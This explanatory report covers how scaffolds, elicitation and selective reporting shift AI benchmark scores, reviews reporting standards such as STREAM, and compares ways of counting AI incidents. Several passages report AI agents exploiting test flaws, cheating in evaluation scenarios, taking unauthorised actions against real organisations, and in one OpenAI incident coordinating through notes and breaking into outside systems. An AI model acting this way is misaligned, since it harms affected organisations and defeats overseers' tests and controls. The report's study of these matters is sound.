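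*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three harnesses on 139 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. One harness was a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Another made the model write a plan first. The third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer, all played by the same model. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 points between its best and worst harness, while GPT-5.5's differed by only 6. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness, but the results did not support this.

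The 28-point gap depends on how the reporter scores interrupted runs. A software fault interrupted many of the Opus runs, and the gap is 28 points if those runs are left out but 14 if they count as wrong answers. On the easier tasks, leaving them out shrinks the gap from 13 points to 3. Some of the gap may also come from the web tool, because the simple loop had a different one from the other two harnesses, although a developer running its own test could choose the tool as well.

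Harnesses mattered much less in another comparison. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests critics' suggestion that METR's general-purpose harnesses understate what models can do, by comparing them with the harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. When METR resampled its results many times, Anthropic's harness outperformed METR's in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's did so in only 14.5% with GPT-5. Quadrupling Opus 4.5's token budget in Anthropic's harness, from 8 million to 32 million, barely changed the result.

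METR's checks probably favoured the companies' harnesses. METR looked for tasks on which those harnesses had done much worse than its own, and re-scored some correct answers that the marking software had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks. The companies' harnesses still didn't outperform METR's. However, METR warns that its versions of the companies' harnesses were rough, and that a GPT-5 model tuned for OpenAI's harness might have done better.

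Results on coding benchmarks fall between these two. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports Epoch AI's findings on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. Changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Changing the company that hosted the model moved scores even more. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found differences of no more than 8 points between harnesses, most of them too small to distinguish from chance. The harnesses differed more in token use, and one could use 40 times as many tokens as another for each task solved.

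In these studies, the effect of the harness depends on the model, the tasks and how poor the worst harness is, so they don't support a single correction for every score. The harness also seems to change scores more than rankings. Starace cites a study of 33 harnesses by Ndzomga (2026), in which scores became harder to predict when the harness changed but the order of the models stayed stable. If that holds generally, elicitation is a bigger problem for safety thresholds than for leaderboards that test every model in the same way. Starace also cites an estimate that Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. If a developer's policy required safeguards at 50%, the amount of elicitation would determine whether the model needed them.

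Even testers with no stake in the result don't always treat models equally. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models in its main time-horizon study, and less on the others. METR's estimates are also imprecise. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Someone who wanted to make the model sound weak or strong could accurately quote the low or high end of that range.

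### Academic papers that test old models

Figures can also mislead when the people who publish them have little to gain from the error. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined academic papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. A search of a scholarly database for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 returned 112,303 records. A language model then selected 18,574 papers that met the study's criteria and extracted their details.

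The study measured how far each paper was behind using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and sets GPT-5 at 150. Each paper's gap is the score of the best model available to the public when its researchers ran their tests, minus the score of the best model in the paper. The median gap among the 12,668 papers with usable data was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap grew by about 4 points with each year of publication.

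The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests are assumed to have taken place. Most papers don't give a date, so Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap would be 14.84 points if the tests took place on the day of publication, and 3.83 if they took place a year earlier. Among the 746 usable papers that state a date, the median gap was 3.52. Those papers may not be typical, since medical researchers state dates far more often than coding researchers do. The direction of the result is much more secure than the figure of 10.45, because the median paper was behind under every assumption they tried.

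Using an old model matters more when a paper's conclusions go beyond that model, and Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI or language models in general. Only 21% of the full papers on models with an optional reasoning mode state whether it was on. A doctor who reads that AI fails at a diagnostic task may therefore be reading about a cheap older model with its reasoning switched off. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist of details that researchers should report.

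This probably understates what current AI can do, though Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests with newer models. In their illustration, nine successive downgrades reduce a score on SWE-bench Verified from 80.8% to 9.9%. This is weak evidence, because six of the nine steps are interpolated and the three measured ones also switch to an older model.

There is little sign that researchers choose old models to make AI look bad. If they did, papers with negative conclusions should test models that are further behind than those in papers with positive ones. The estimated difference was 0.29 points in the other direction and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This doesn't rule out bias in particular papers, but slow publication, limited budgets and restricted access to new models could explain the use of old models without it. Gringras and Salahshoor say they are not accusing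 individual researchers of bad faith, and they don't try to estimate how much each cause contributes.

Scores can also be overstated when no developer is being strategic. Suppose ten developers have equally good models and each tests its model once on the 400-question test. The highest score will be about 3 points too high on average, the same as if one developer had published the best of ten runs. The error comes from picking the top score in the ranking, so a journalist who reports that score will pass on the error.

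### Room for distortion and evidence of intent

Studies that hold the model fixed can measure how much a reporter's choices change its score. Starace found a 28-point gap between two available scores for Claude Opus 4.7, but the experiment doesn't show which score a developer would publish or why. A company that reports the higher one may be exaggerating, or it may have built a good harness. Meta's 27 variants are similarly ambiguous. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often finish with several candidates and have to pick one, and LMArena thinks it is good if the leaderboard helps them find the best.

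Evidence of intent must come from other sources, such as a mismatch between the product tested and the product released, or testimony from people inside the company. The Llama 4 release provides some of both. Meta's Maverick model took second place on the leaderboard, but the version tested there was not the one developers could download. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard operator's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. Arena now requires companies that use its early-release option to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical.

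Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further in a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him as saying that the results were "fudged a little bit", and reports that the team used different models for different benchmarks. He was leaving to start his own company and was critical of Meta's AI operation, so he was not neutral. Birchtree's *Meta got tricky with LLM benchmarks* notes that Ahmad Al-Dahle, a Meta executive, had denied the accusations when they first appeared. Still, LeCun's remark is better evidence of intent than any comparison of scores, because he was in a position to know how Meta had produced its scores.

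A developer's own records could provide stronger evidence, because they would show how many runs it made, which it discarded, and whether it chose a harness before or after seeing the scores. Researchers can already make some of this visible by registering their plans in advance. Starace registered the harnesses, tasks and predictions before collecting any data, then listed the departures from the plan, including a decision to leave the models' reasoning modes off to save money.

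## What the proposed reporting standards for capability tests fix and leave open

Starace voluntarily registered a plan and listed the departures from it. Several proposed standards call for similar disclosures from every tester. They specify in detail what a tester should report, but mostly leave the choice of tests, harness and budget to the tester.

Under a disclosure standard, developers report how they tested their models but may use different methods. Suppose one developer allows its model three attempts at each task and a rival allows one. Both would publish the number of attempts, so readers would know not to compare the scores. A common method would give both models the same number of attempts, so that readers could compare the results directly.

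### STREAM's 28 criteria

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what developers should disclose in model reports, the documents they publish about their testing of new models. It covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that test skills relevant to chemical and biological weapons. Its writers come from organisations including GovAI, METR and SecureBio, which builds biosecurity tests. They took comments from 23 outside experts, some from AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups.

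The first three criteria concern relevance. A report should say which capability each test measures and which threat it relates to, such as a novice trying to make a known pathogen. It should say which scores would indicate that the model has or lacks the dangerous capability, and whether the developer set those scores before running the test. It should also include a sample question and answer, redacted if necessary, and say whether the sample is typical.

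Nine criteria cover the test and its marking. Every report should give the number of questions, the answer format, the scoring rule and where the answer key came from. If people marked the answers, the report should describe who they were, how they marked and how often they agreed. If a model marked them, the report should name the model, describe its instructions and state whether anyone checked its marks against marks from people or another model.

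Three criteria cover elicitation. The developer should say which version of the model it tested and whether that is the version it released. It should say which safeguards were on and how hard the testers tried to bypass them. It should also describe the prompts, tools, harness and sampling strategy and, for full credit, the limits on time or tokens. Three more criteria cover results. The developer should report summary statistics such as the mean and the maximum, a measure of uncertainty with the number of runs, and any results under other test conditions.

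The next five criteria cover the reference point for judging a model's results. A developer that compares its model with people should describe how it recruited them, what they scored, and what time, tools and incentives they had. One that doesn't should explain why and offer another reference point.

The last five apply to the report as a whole. The developer would state its conclusion about risk, the evidence behind it, and the results that would have changed it. It would also state how performance might improve over the next three to six months, how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed about what the results meant.

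A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and one point for meeting the fuller version. McCaslin and colleagues think a report needs full marks on every criterion before outsiders can scrutinise the tests properly. A developer can withhold a hazardous or proprietary detail without losing marks if it shows the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then vouches for it in the report.

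STREAM grades how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a developer can earn full marks for a bad test that it describes well. It also grades each reported test separately, so a developer's grades don't suffer if it never runs a test or leaves one out of the report. The criterion on the number of test runs requires only the number behind the published statistics. Read literally, this would let a developer run a test ten times, publish the best result and report one run. Some requirements, such as flagging a change to a test designer's recommended method, apply only "where applicable". McCaslin and colleagues concede that outsiders will often be unable to tell when a developer has ignored these, so a breach may not affect the grade.

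### Three model reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write the standard. Two graded most of the tests independently, though only one made the first assessment of the Gemini report. All three then settled disagreements and invited the companies to object.

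Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated marking, so at most 23 apply to a test with one kind of marker. Sixteen of these were each met at least partly by one or more reports, eight of them in full. No report met the other seven even in part. These include giving a sample question, describing elicitation in detail and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

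Scores for individual tests were much lower than this combined total. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

All three reports included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. Google's was the only one to give labelled confidence intervals for the test and the only one to leave out the human scores. Danger and commercial secrecy are unlikely to explain these omissions, because in each case a competitor had published the missing item. Those concerns could explain some of the seven gaps that all three companies share. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may fear helping attackers, giving away valuable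 elicitation methods or letting test questions leak into training data. They recommend publishing a single redacted question and showing the elicitation details to an outsider. The gap on elicitation is probably the most serious, because the choice of harness alone can change a score substantially.

The o3 report also shows the limits of disclosure. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the virology test in a format with one correct answer per question, and both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested them in its recommended format, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this work, even though OpenAI had disclosed the format. Developers use such comparisons to argue that a new model is safe. Under STREAM, the report might also have included a warning about the format, but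 someone still had to run the harder test to find the nine-point difference. There is no sign that OpenAI chose the easier format to hide anything, since SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out.

Reed and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they added published expert scores to Google's results. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. But the researchers note that the experts took the virology test in a harder format than the model did. That comparison therefore favors the model.

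Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons but gave no sample question, so readers couldn't tell whether the test measured recall of facts or the ability to plan. A test this short is also imprecise. A model that would get half of such questions right in the long run would score within about 17 percentage points of 50% on 95% of such tests.

Three reports are a small, non-random sample. Reed and colleagues chose companies that already disclosed a lot, while some others had published no report on their leading models, so typical practice at the time was probably worse. The reports also came out before STREAM, so the study can't show whether the standard changes what developers disclose.

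Later comparisons have used other checklists. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) covers models from eight companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. It notes that Anthropic followed good practice by running its final safety tests on the version it released, but did not evaluate chemical risk. STREAM would not penalise that omission. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) scored the documentation of 50 models against their own framework and gave xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic about 80%. Their scores don't show that Anthropic's reporting had improved since Claude 4, because the framework covers documentation in general, including technical specifications.

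### The International Network's best practice

*Best Practice*, completed in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, goes slightly further towards a common method. It advises outside evaluators on automated tests, in which software or another model marks the answers. The Network's members are government bodies from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. China, home to several leading developers, is not a member.

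The document grew out of a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists eight points on which members agreed. Evaluators should:

- set a clear objective before testing
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- match elicitation to the purpose of the test
- check the quality of the results
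- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- take steps to make results robust, including estimates of uncertainty
- consider different languages and cultures.

NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from the US standards agency, calls this consensus "preliminary".

It is also easy to agree with. The harder matters are among the five questions members left open: whether evaluations need a theory of how a capability could lead to harm, what to do first when resources are limited, what to keep secret, how to test whole AI systems as well as models, and how flexible report templates should be. A rigid template would make reports easier to compare but might not suit every kind of test, and the participants reached no consensus on how much flexibility to allow. AISI's *International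 evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists later papers by the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes on three of the five questions, but none on templates.

Under the July document, evaluators who compare models should always use the same scoring criteria and graders. They should hold prompts and settings constant only if the purpose of the test requires it, because a prompt that suits one model may reveal little about another. Using the same criteria and graders makes scores comparable within one evaluator's study, but not necessarily between studies, because another evaluator may choose different graders.

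Its most specific rule is that evaluators should adjust prompts and settings on one part of a test and calculate the reported score on another part, which they have not looked at. As a starting point, the Network suggests using 70 to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final score. This split stops evaluators from fitting the set-up to the questions that count, but the score is less precise because it rests on fewer questions. In the earlier example of a 400-question test, about 100 questions would remain for scoring, and the score's standard error would double from 2 points to 4. Choosing the best of ten such scores, each on fresh questions, would then add about 6 points instead of 3. The document allows other proportions, and a larger test would reduce the error.

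The Network also tells evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why. These records could expose the selective reporting that STREAM's rule on runs might miss, but only if evaluators publish them or let someone inspect them.

The proposed standards advise evaluators to check that early results are broadly consistent with published scores, including the developer's own, and to investigate large discrepancies. This is sensible because a faulty set-up can make a model look much weaker than it is. But it could also bias independent scores towards those of developers. If a published score is inflated, an evaluator who looks for mistakes only when its results disagree with that score will tend to correct the mistakes that lowered its own score and miss those that raised it.

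The document has no legal force. It describes what outside evaluators, not developers, "should" do, and it sets no penalties. It builds on a draft, also for voluntary adoption, that NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened for comment until March 2026. The closest thing to an obligation that it cites is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. Developers can choose to sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act.

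The document's scope is also narrow. It leaves out agentic tests (tests of AI agents), although much of its advice applies to them. Some of the most prominent capability figures, such as the Remote Labor Index and METR's time horizons, come from agentic tests and so fall outside the agreed practice. AISI says the Network will give particular attention to agentic capabilities next. The document also leaves out attempts to break safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, assessments that need expert judgement, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do a task. It doesn't cover how to design new tests or interpret results.

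### Finding the gaps in published results

Two other proposals add information that STREAM and the Network mostly leave out. One, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), collects results that organisations have already published and flags what is missing. Evaluators don't have to complete a new form, and a partly filled card is acceptable. The system covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published record lacks at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

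The cards also show that organisations rarely repeat each other's tests, since 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark had scores from only one party. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Organisations may be more likely to repeat controversial or popular tests, so this rate might not hold for other tests. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about a score that only the developer has reported.

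In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose that reports describe the evaluators' expertise, access and resources, and state who selected and paid them. They use "audit" for any formal evaluation, including a developer's own. They graded 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what was tested, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity, which covers selection and pay. Some evaluators have voluntarily adopted rules on independence. SecureBio, for example, follows an expanded version of the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard.

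### A fixed harness or the best one

A common method has to specify a harness, but no single harness suits every purpose. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of capability claim. A controlled comparison shows which model does better under the same conditions, so both models should have the same tasks, scoring, budget and harness or set of harnesses. A strongest-elicitation test measures what a model can do with the best set-up a capable user could reasonably build, so the harness should suit the model.

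OpenAI gives the example of testing GPT-5.5 on simulated computer networks used to measure hacking ability. The model did better when the harness used compaction, which preserves important information during a long task. A standard harness without compaction would therefore have understated what the model could do.

The choice of standard harness can determine which model scores higher. Suppose model A solves 60% of tasks in a plain harness and 62% with compaction, while model B solves 50% and 70%. A leads by 10 points in the plain harness, but B leads by 8 with compaction. Both comparisons are fair in the sense that the models face identical conditions.

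A fixed token budget can have the same effect. OpenAI cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Scores were still rising at the higher limit. A standard with a 10-million-token cap could have ranked the models consistently and still understated what an attacker with more money could do.

OpenAI accepts that fixed methods are sometimes appropriate and cites METR's time-horizon estimates as a good example. METR uses the same tasks, scoring and small set of harnesses for the models it reports together. When it expanded the tasks and changed its testing software, it announced the change and retested models. But even a fixed method needs rules for judging odd results. For example, METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 hours after reviewers disallowed successes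 that the model had achieved by exploiting flaws in the tests.

OpenAI has an interest in which harness becomes standard. It suggests its own open-source Codex CLI as a possible shared harness for coding tests, and asks evaluators to run its models in Codex at least as a baseline. The baseline request is reasonable because many customers use the models that way. A shared harness built by one competitor is harder to justify, even though METR found no advantage from OpenAI's harness when it tested GPT-5.

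Reporting several set-ups would avoid having to choose one. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) proposes this for safety tests, using a table with a row for each kind of safety and a column for each set-up. The paper's results suggest that a single number can hide large differences between set-ups. One harness, which split the work into parts and then combined the answers, lowered the rate of safe answers on a test of truthfulness by 1 to 38 points, depending on the model. When the paper appeared, AI developers had not yet added the table to their model reports.

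### Whether to fix a method now

The argument for a common method is that disclosure leaves developers with too many choices. Suppose a developer can pick from three harnesses, three budgets and two scoring rules, which gives it 18 possible headline scores. Even if these choices made no real difference, the highest of the 18 scores would be about 3.6 points too high on average through luck, assuming a standard error of 2 points and fresh questions each time. If a standard fixed the harness and the budget, the developer would have only two scores to choose from, and the higher would be about 1.1 points too high on average. A disclosure standard could achieve something similar only if it required the developer to report all 18 scores.

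One objection to setting standards now is that the science is too young. SecureBio's virology test supports this, since a standard that adopted it in early 2025 might have locked in the easier format, in which o1 and o3 look equally capable. The choice of what to measure is also unsettled. In comments on NIST's draft, Princeton University researchers argued that accuracy is not enough and that evaluators should also try to measure reliability. A standard that made accuracy the main measure would favour models that often succeed but fail unpredictably.

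Developers can also train models for a fixed test. The Network's document warns that models trained on a benchmark's content or format may score higher than they would on unfamiliar questions, and it recommends keeping questions or answers private. But outsiders can't judge the quality of questions they can't see, such as Anthropic's 33 questions on biological weapons.

The problem is worse for dangerous subjects. If every developer had to run the same detailed test on making pathogens, many more people would need copies of it, and some of the questions and answers might help an attacker. STREAM's arrangement keeps sensitive details from the public by having an independent body see them and vouch for them, but this works only if readers trust that body.

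A central tester could address both leakage and training to the test. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that grades models on exclusive data in selected areas. NIST sets the tests for every model, so the method is common to all of them. But participation is voluntary, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, so a developer that expects a bad score can stay away. The same article reports that the first phase accepts only a few outside models and tasks, and that NIST has cautioned against reading too much into early results.

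NIST has also drafted a framework to help organisations build their own assessments instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The two projects are compatible, because a hospital choosing a model needs to test it on the hospital's own tasks, while a government comparing developers needs to use the same test for all of them.

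The objections are weaker for reporting and scoring rules than for elicitation. A standard could already require developers to report every final run, state the number of attempts and score all models by the same rule, because none of this depends on finding the ideal harness. For elicitation, it could ask for two scores, one from a fixed harness and budget and one from the developer's best set-up. Retesting models when the method changes, as METR does, is a reasonable answer to the worry about standardizing too early, though it costs more. Even with two scores, a developer near a safety threshold could put little effort into its "best" set-up, and a written description of that set-up might not reveal the lack of effort.

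The table compares how STREAM and the Network's document treat each choice. "Fixed" means the text specifies what to do, and "disclosed" means the reporter makes the choice and describes it.

| Choice or type of test | STREAM | Network document |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests to run | Untouched | Disclosed, with reasons |
| Scoring rule | Disclosed | Fixed within a comparison, but the evaluator picks the rule |
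| Harness, prompts and budget | Disclosed | Disclosed; held constant only if the purpose requires it |
| Separate questions for tuning and final score | Untouched | Fixed, with flexible proportions |
| Discarded runs and settings | Mostly untouched | Recorded, though not necessarily published |
| Safeguards on or off | Disclosed | Disclosed |
| Score that indicates danger | Disclosed | Untouched |
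| Who selected and paid the evaluator | Untouched | Untouched; Audit Cards ask for disclosure |
| Chemical and biological benchmarks | Covered | Covered if marking is automated |
| Cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | No version yet | Covered only for automated, non-agentic tests |
| Long agentic tasks | Covered for chemical and biological benchmarks only | Out of scope; further work planned |
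| Tests of how likely a model is to misbehave | No version yet | Out of scope |
| Uplift studies | Preliminary advice only | Out of scope; NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a draft for comment in November |

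## How many AI incidents there are under different definitions

People who write standards for capability tests mostly agree on what to measure but disagree on how. With incidents, they also disagree on what to count, and the totals vary widely. Around the middle of 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID). The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which probably draws on much of the same news, had 9,218 incidents and another 5,312 hazards. California has required developers to report the most serious incidents since January, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no AI agent's breakout has clearly met the state's definition.

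### Two databases built from the news

Definitions explain little of the gap between the databases. The AIID has less than a sixth as many incidents as the OECD's monitor, even though only the AIID includes near misses in its main total. The AIID counts any event in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to one of four kinds of harm: injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or certain legal rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD classifies events that could plausibly lead to such harm as hazards, and its monitor lists them separately.

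Most of the difference probably comes from how the two projects find events and decide which stories belong together. The AIID had received 5,866 submissions, mostly news articles. Of these, 4,932 came from 123 named people and the rest from anonymous contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some use searches or alerts. Human editors then sort the submissions into distinct incidents. If a few of the busiest contributors stopped submitting, the number of new incidents recorded would probably fall even if AI systems were doing as much harm as before.

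The OECD automates this work. A news service supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard or neither. The system processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so it may treat related articles published further apart as separate events. A single death could produce one entry when the family sues, another when a judge rules and a third when the company settles. The filters also let through articles about a general pattern of harm instead of one event, which Mengesha and colleagues call composite narratives.

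Most of the entries in an incident count can be duplicates or composite narratives. Mengesha and colleagues looked for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor returned eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing duplicates and composite narratives, the researchers had one case for 2024 and three for 2025. The raw count rose nearly tenfold, but the cleaned figures are too small to establish any trend.

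The same search of the AIID found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Six of the 12 were individual cases, three were reports of safety tests and three were composite narratives. One composite covers an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, so that entry represents a very large number of people. Using software, the researchers estimated that the 12 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. An entry in these databases can therefore cover part of one event or thousands of events.

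### Harms that never become news

Before a harm can enter either database, someone must notice it, attribute it to AI and record it. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the report must reach the database, and the harm must fit the database's definition. If 70% of the harms that reached each of these six stages got through it, the database would include about 12% of all harms (0.7⁶). Nobody knows the real percentages, and they surely differ between kinds of harm.

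A fatal crash involving a self-driving car will probably be recorded, because a regulator investigates it and newspapers cover it. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. Each applicant loses a little, no one can afford to sue, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the problem.

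Companies' own monitoring also misses some incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Some effects are so diffuse that a developer will learn of them only if the people affected complain.

Mengesha and colleagues think so many incidents go unreported that even a database with duplicates gives a reasonable lower bound on most kinds of harm. That seems right for the amount of harm, but the counts are a poor guide to trends because they can also change with press interest.

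### Why a count is not a rate

Even a complete count of incidents can't show whether AI systems are becoming more dangerous, because the number of people using them is also growing. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the two effects for chatbots and self-harm. They estimated how many US chatbot conversations each year involved a user seeking support about suicide or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. They counted a bad reply as a harm whether or not anyone was injured.

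No public source gives these numbers, so the researchers estimated them from other data. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this share to the number of Americans using any chatbot each week, which they estimated at 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. This gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Based on OpenAI's tests of its own models, they assumed that 60% of replies were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that.

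On these assumptions, the number of conversations with bad replies rose by two-thirds, from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while their share of relevant conversations fell by nearly half, from about 60% to 33%. Someone arguing for stricter rules could cite the rise in the number, and a developer could cite the fall in the share.

The estimates are rough because the researchers treated ChatGPT as typical of all chatbots and used failure rates that OpenAI measured on deliberately challenging conversations, which may be harder than ordinary ones. After allowing for uncertainty, they estimated a 58.6% probability that use grew while harm per conversation fell, and a 9.8% probability that both grew. The remaining 31.6% of their simulations were inconclusive.

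In a controlled test, the tester knows how many runs there were, so readers can compare models' incident rates without knowing how many customers each model has. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), from the security startup Gray Swan, reports how often AI agents cheated across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

But the number of incidents also depends on how many tasks a model performs. If the test results carried over to ordinary use, a model that cheats in 0.8% of tasks would cheat 8 million times in a billion tasks, while one that cheats in 50.9% would cheat 509,000 times in a million. Customers need the rate to choose a model, but a government needs the count to decide how many investigators to hire.

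An organisation that reports incidents can also make its rate look lower by choosing a larger denominator. Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations in six of the runs that Anthropic reviewed in July, or about one in 23,500. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. The tests and the behaviour differed, so the two rates don't contradict each other. Anthropic's total may also include many runs in which the model couldn't reach the internet. A regulator would learn more from a rate that included only runs in which the model could have done harm.

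### What the OECD's 29 criteria leave to each country

The OECD has also tried to standardise incident reports. Its *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the framework uses the OECD's definition of an incident, which requires actual harm, and that the OECD intends the framework as a global benchmark across countries and industries.

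If two countries adopted the 29 criteria, an analyst could compare their reports field by field. But the framework lets countries tailor their responses to their own laws and policies, and it doesn't specify who must report, how serious an event must be, how soon the report is due or whether anyone checks it. Two countries could therefore follow it fully and still receive very different numbers of reports. For example, if the same 100 incidents occurred in each, a country that required a report of any injury might receive 60 reports, while one that required reports only of deaths might receive three.

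Sidhu and colleagues distinguish conflicting definitions of an incident from disagreement over how to sort incidents. The AIID hosts several category systems, some based on the cause of a failure and others on the harm it did, and nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. These systems can coexist because they serve different purposes. Conflicting definitions are a bigger problem because a legal definition determines who has to report.

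Sidhu and colleagues ask when a single incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. These questions have no agreed answer under any definition. For example, the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) runs from May 12, when an agent left a note for other agents in the company's software repository, to July 19, when OpenAI began stopping the tests. In between, agents took control of part of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, broke into Hugging Face, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters. OpenAI describes all this as one incident, but a database could reasonably record three intrusions.

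### When the law requires a report

The EU's AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents". It defines these as incidents in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Like the OECD's definition, this one excludes near misses.

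The deadline depends on the kind of AI. For high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, a report is due within two days of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days of a death and 15 days in other cases. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", but the Act doesn't specify a number of days. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover.

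California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers only frontier models. It defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
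- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the item on deception covers events that have not yet harmed anyone. Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

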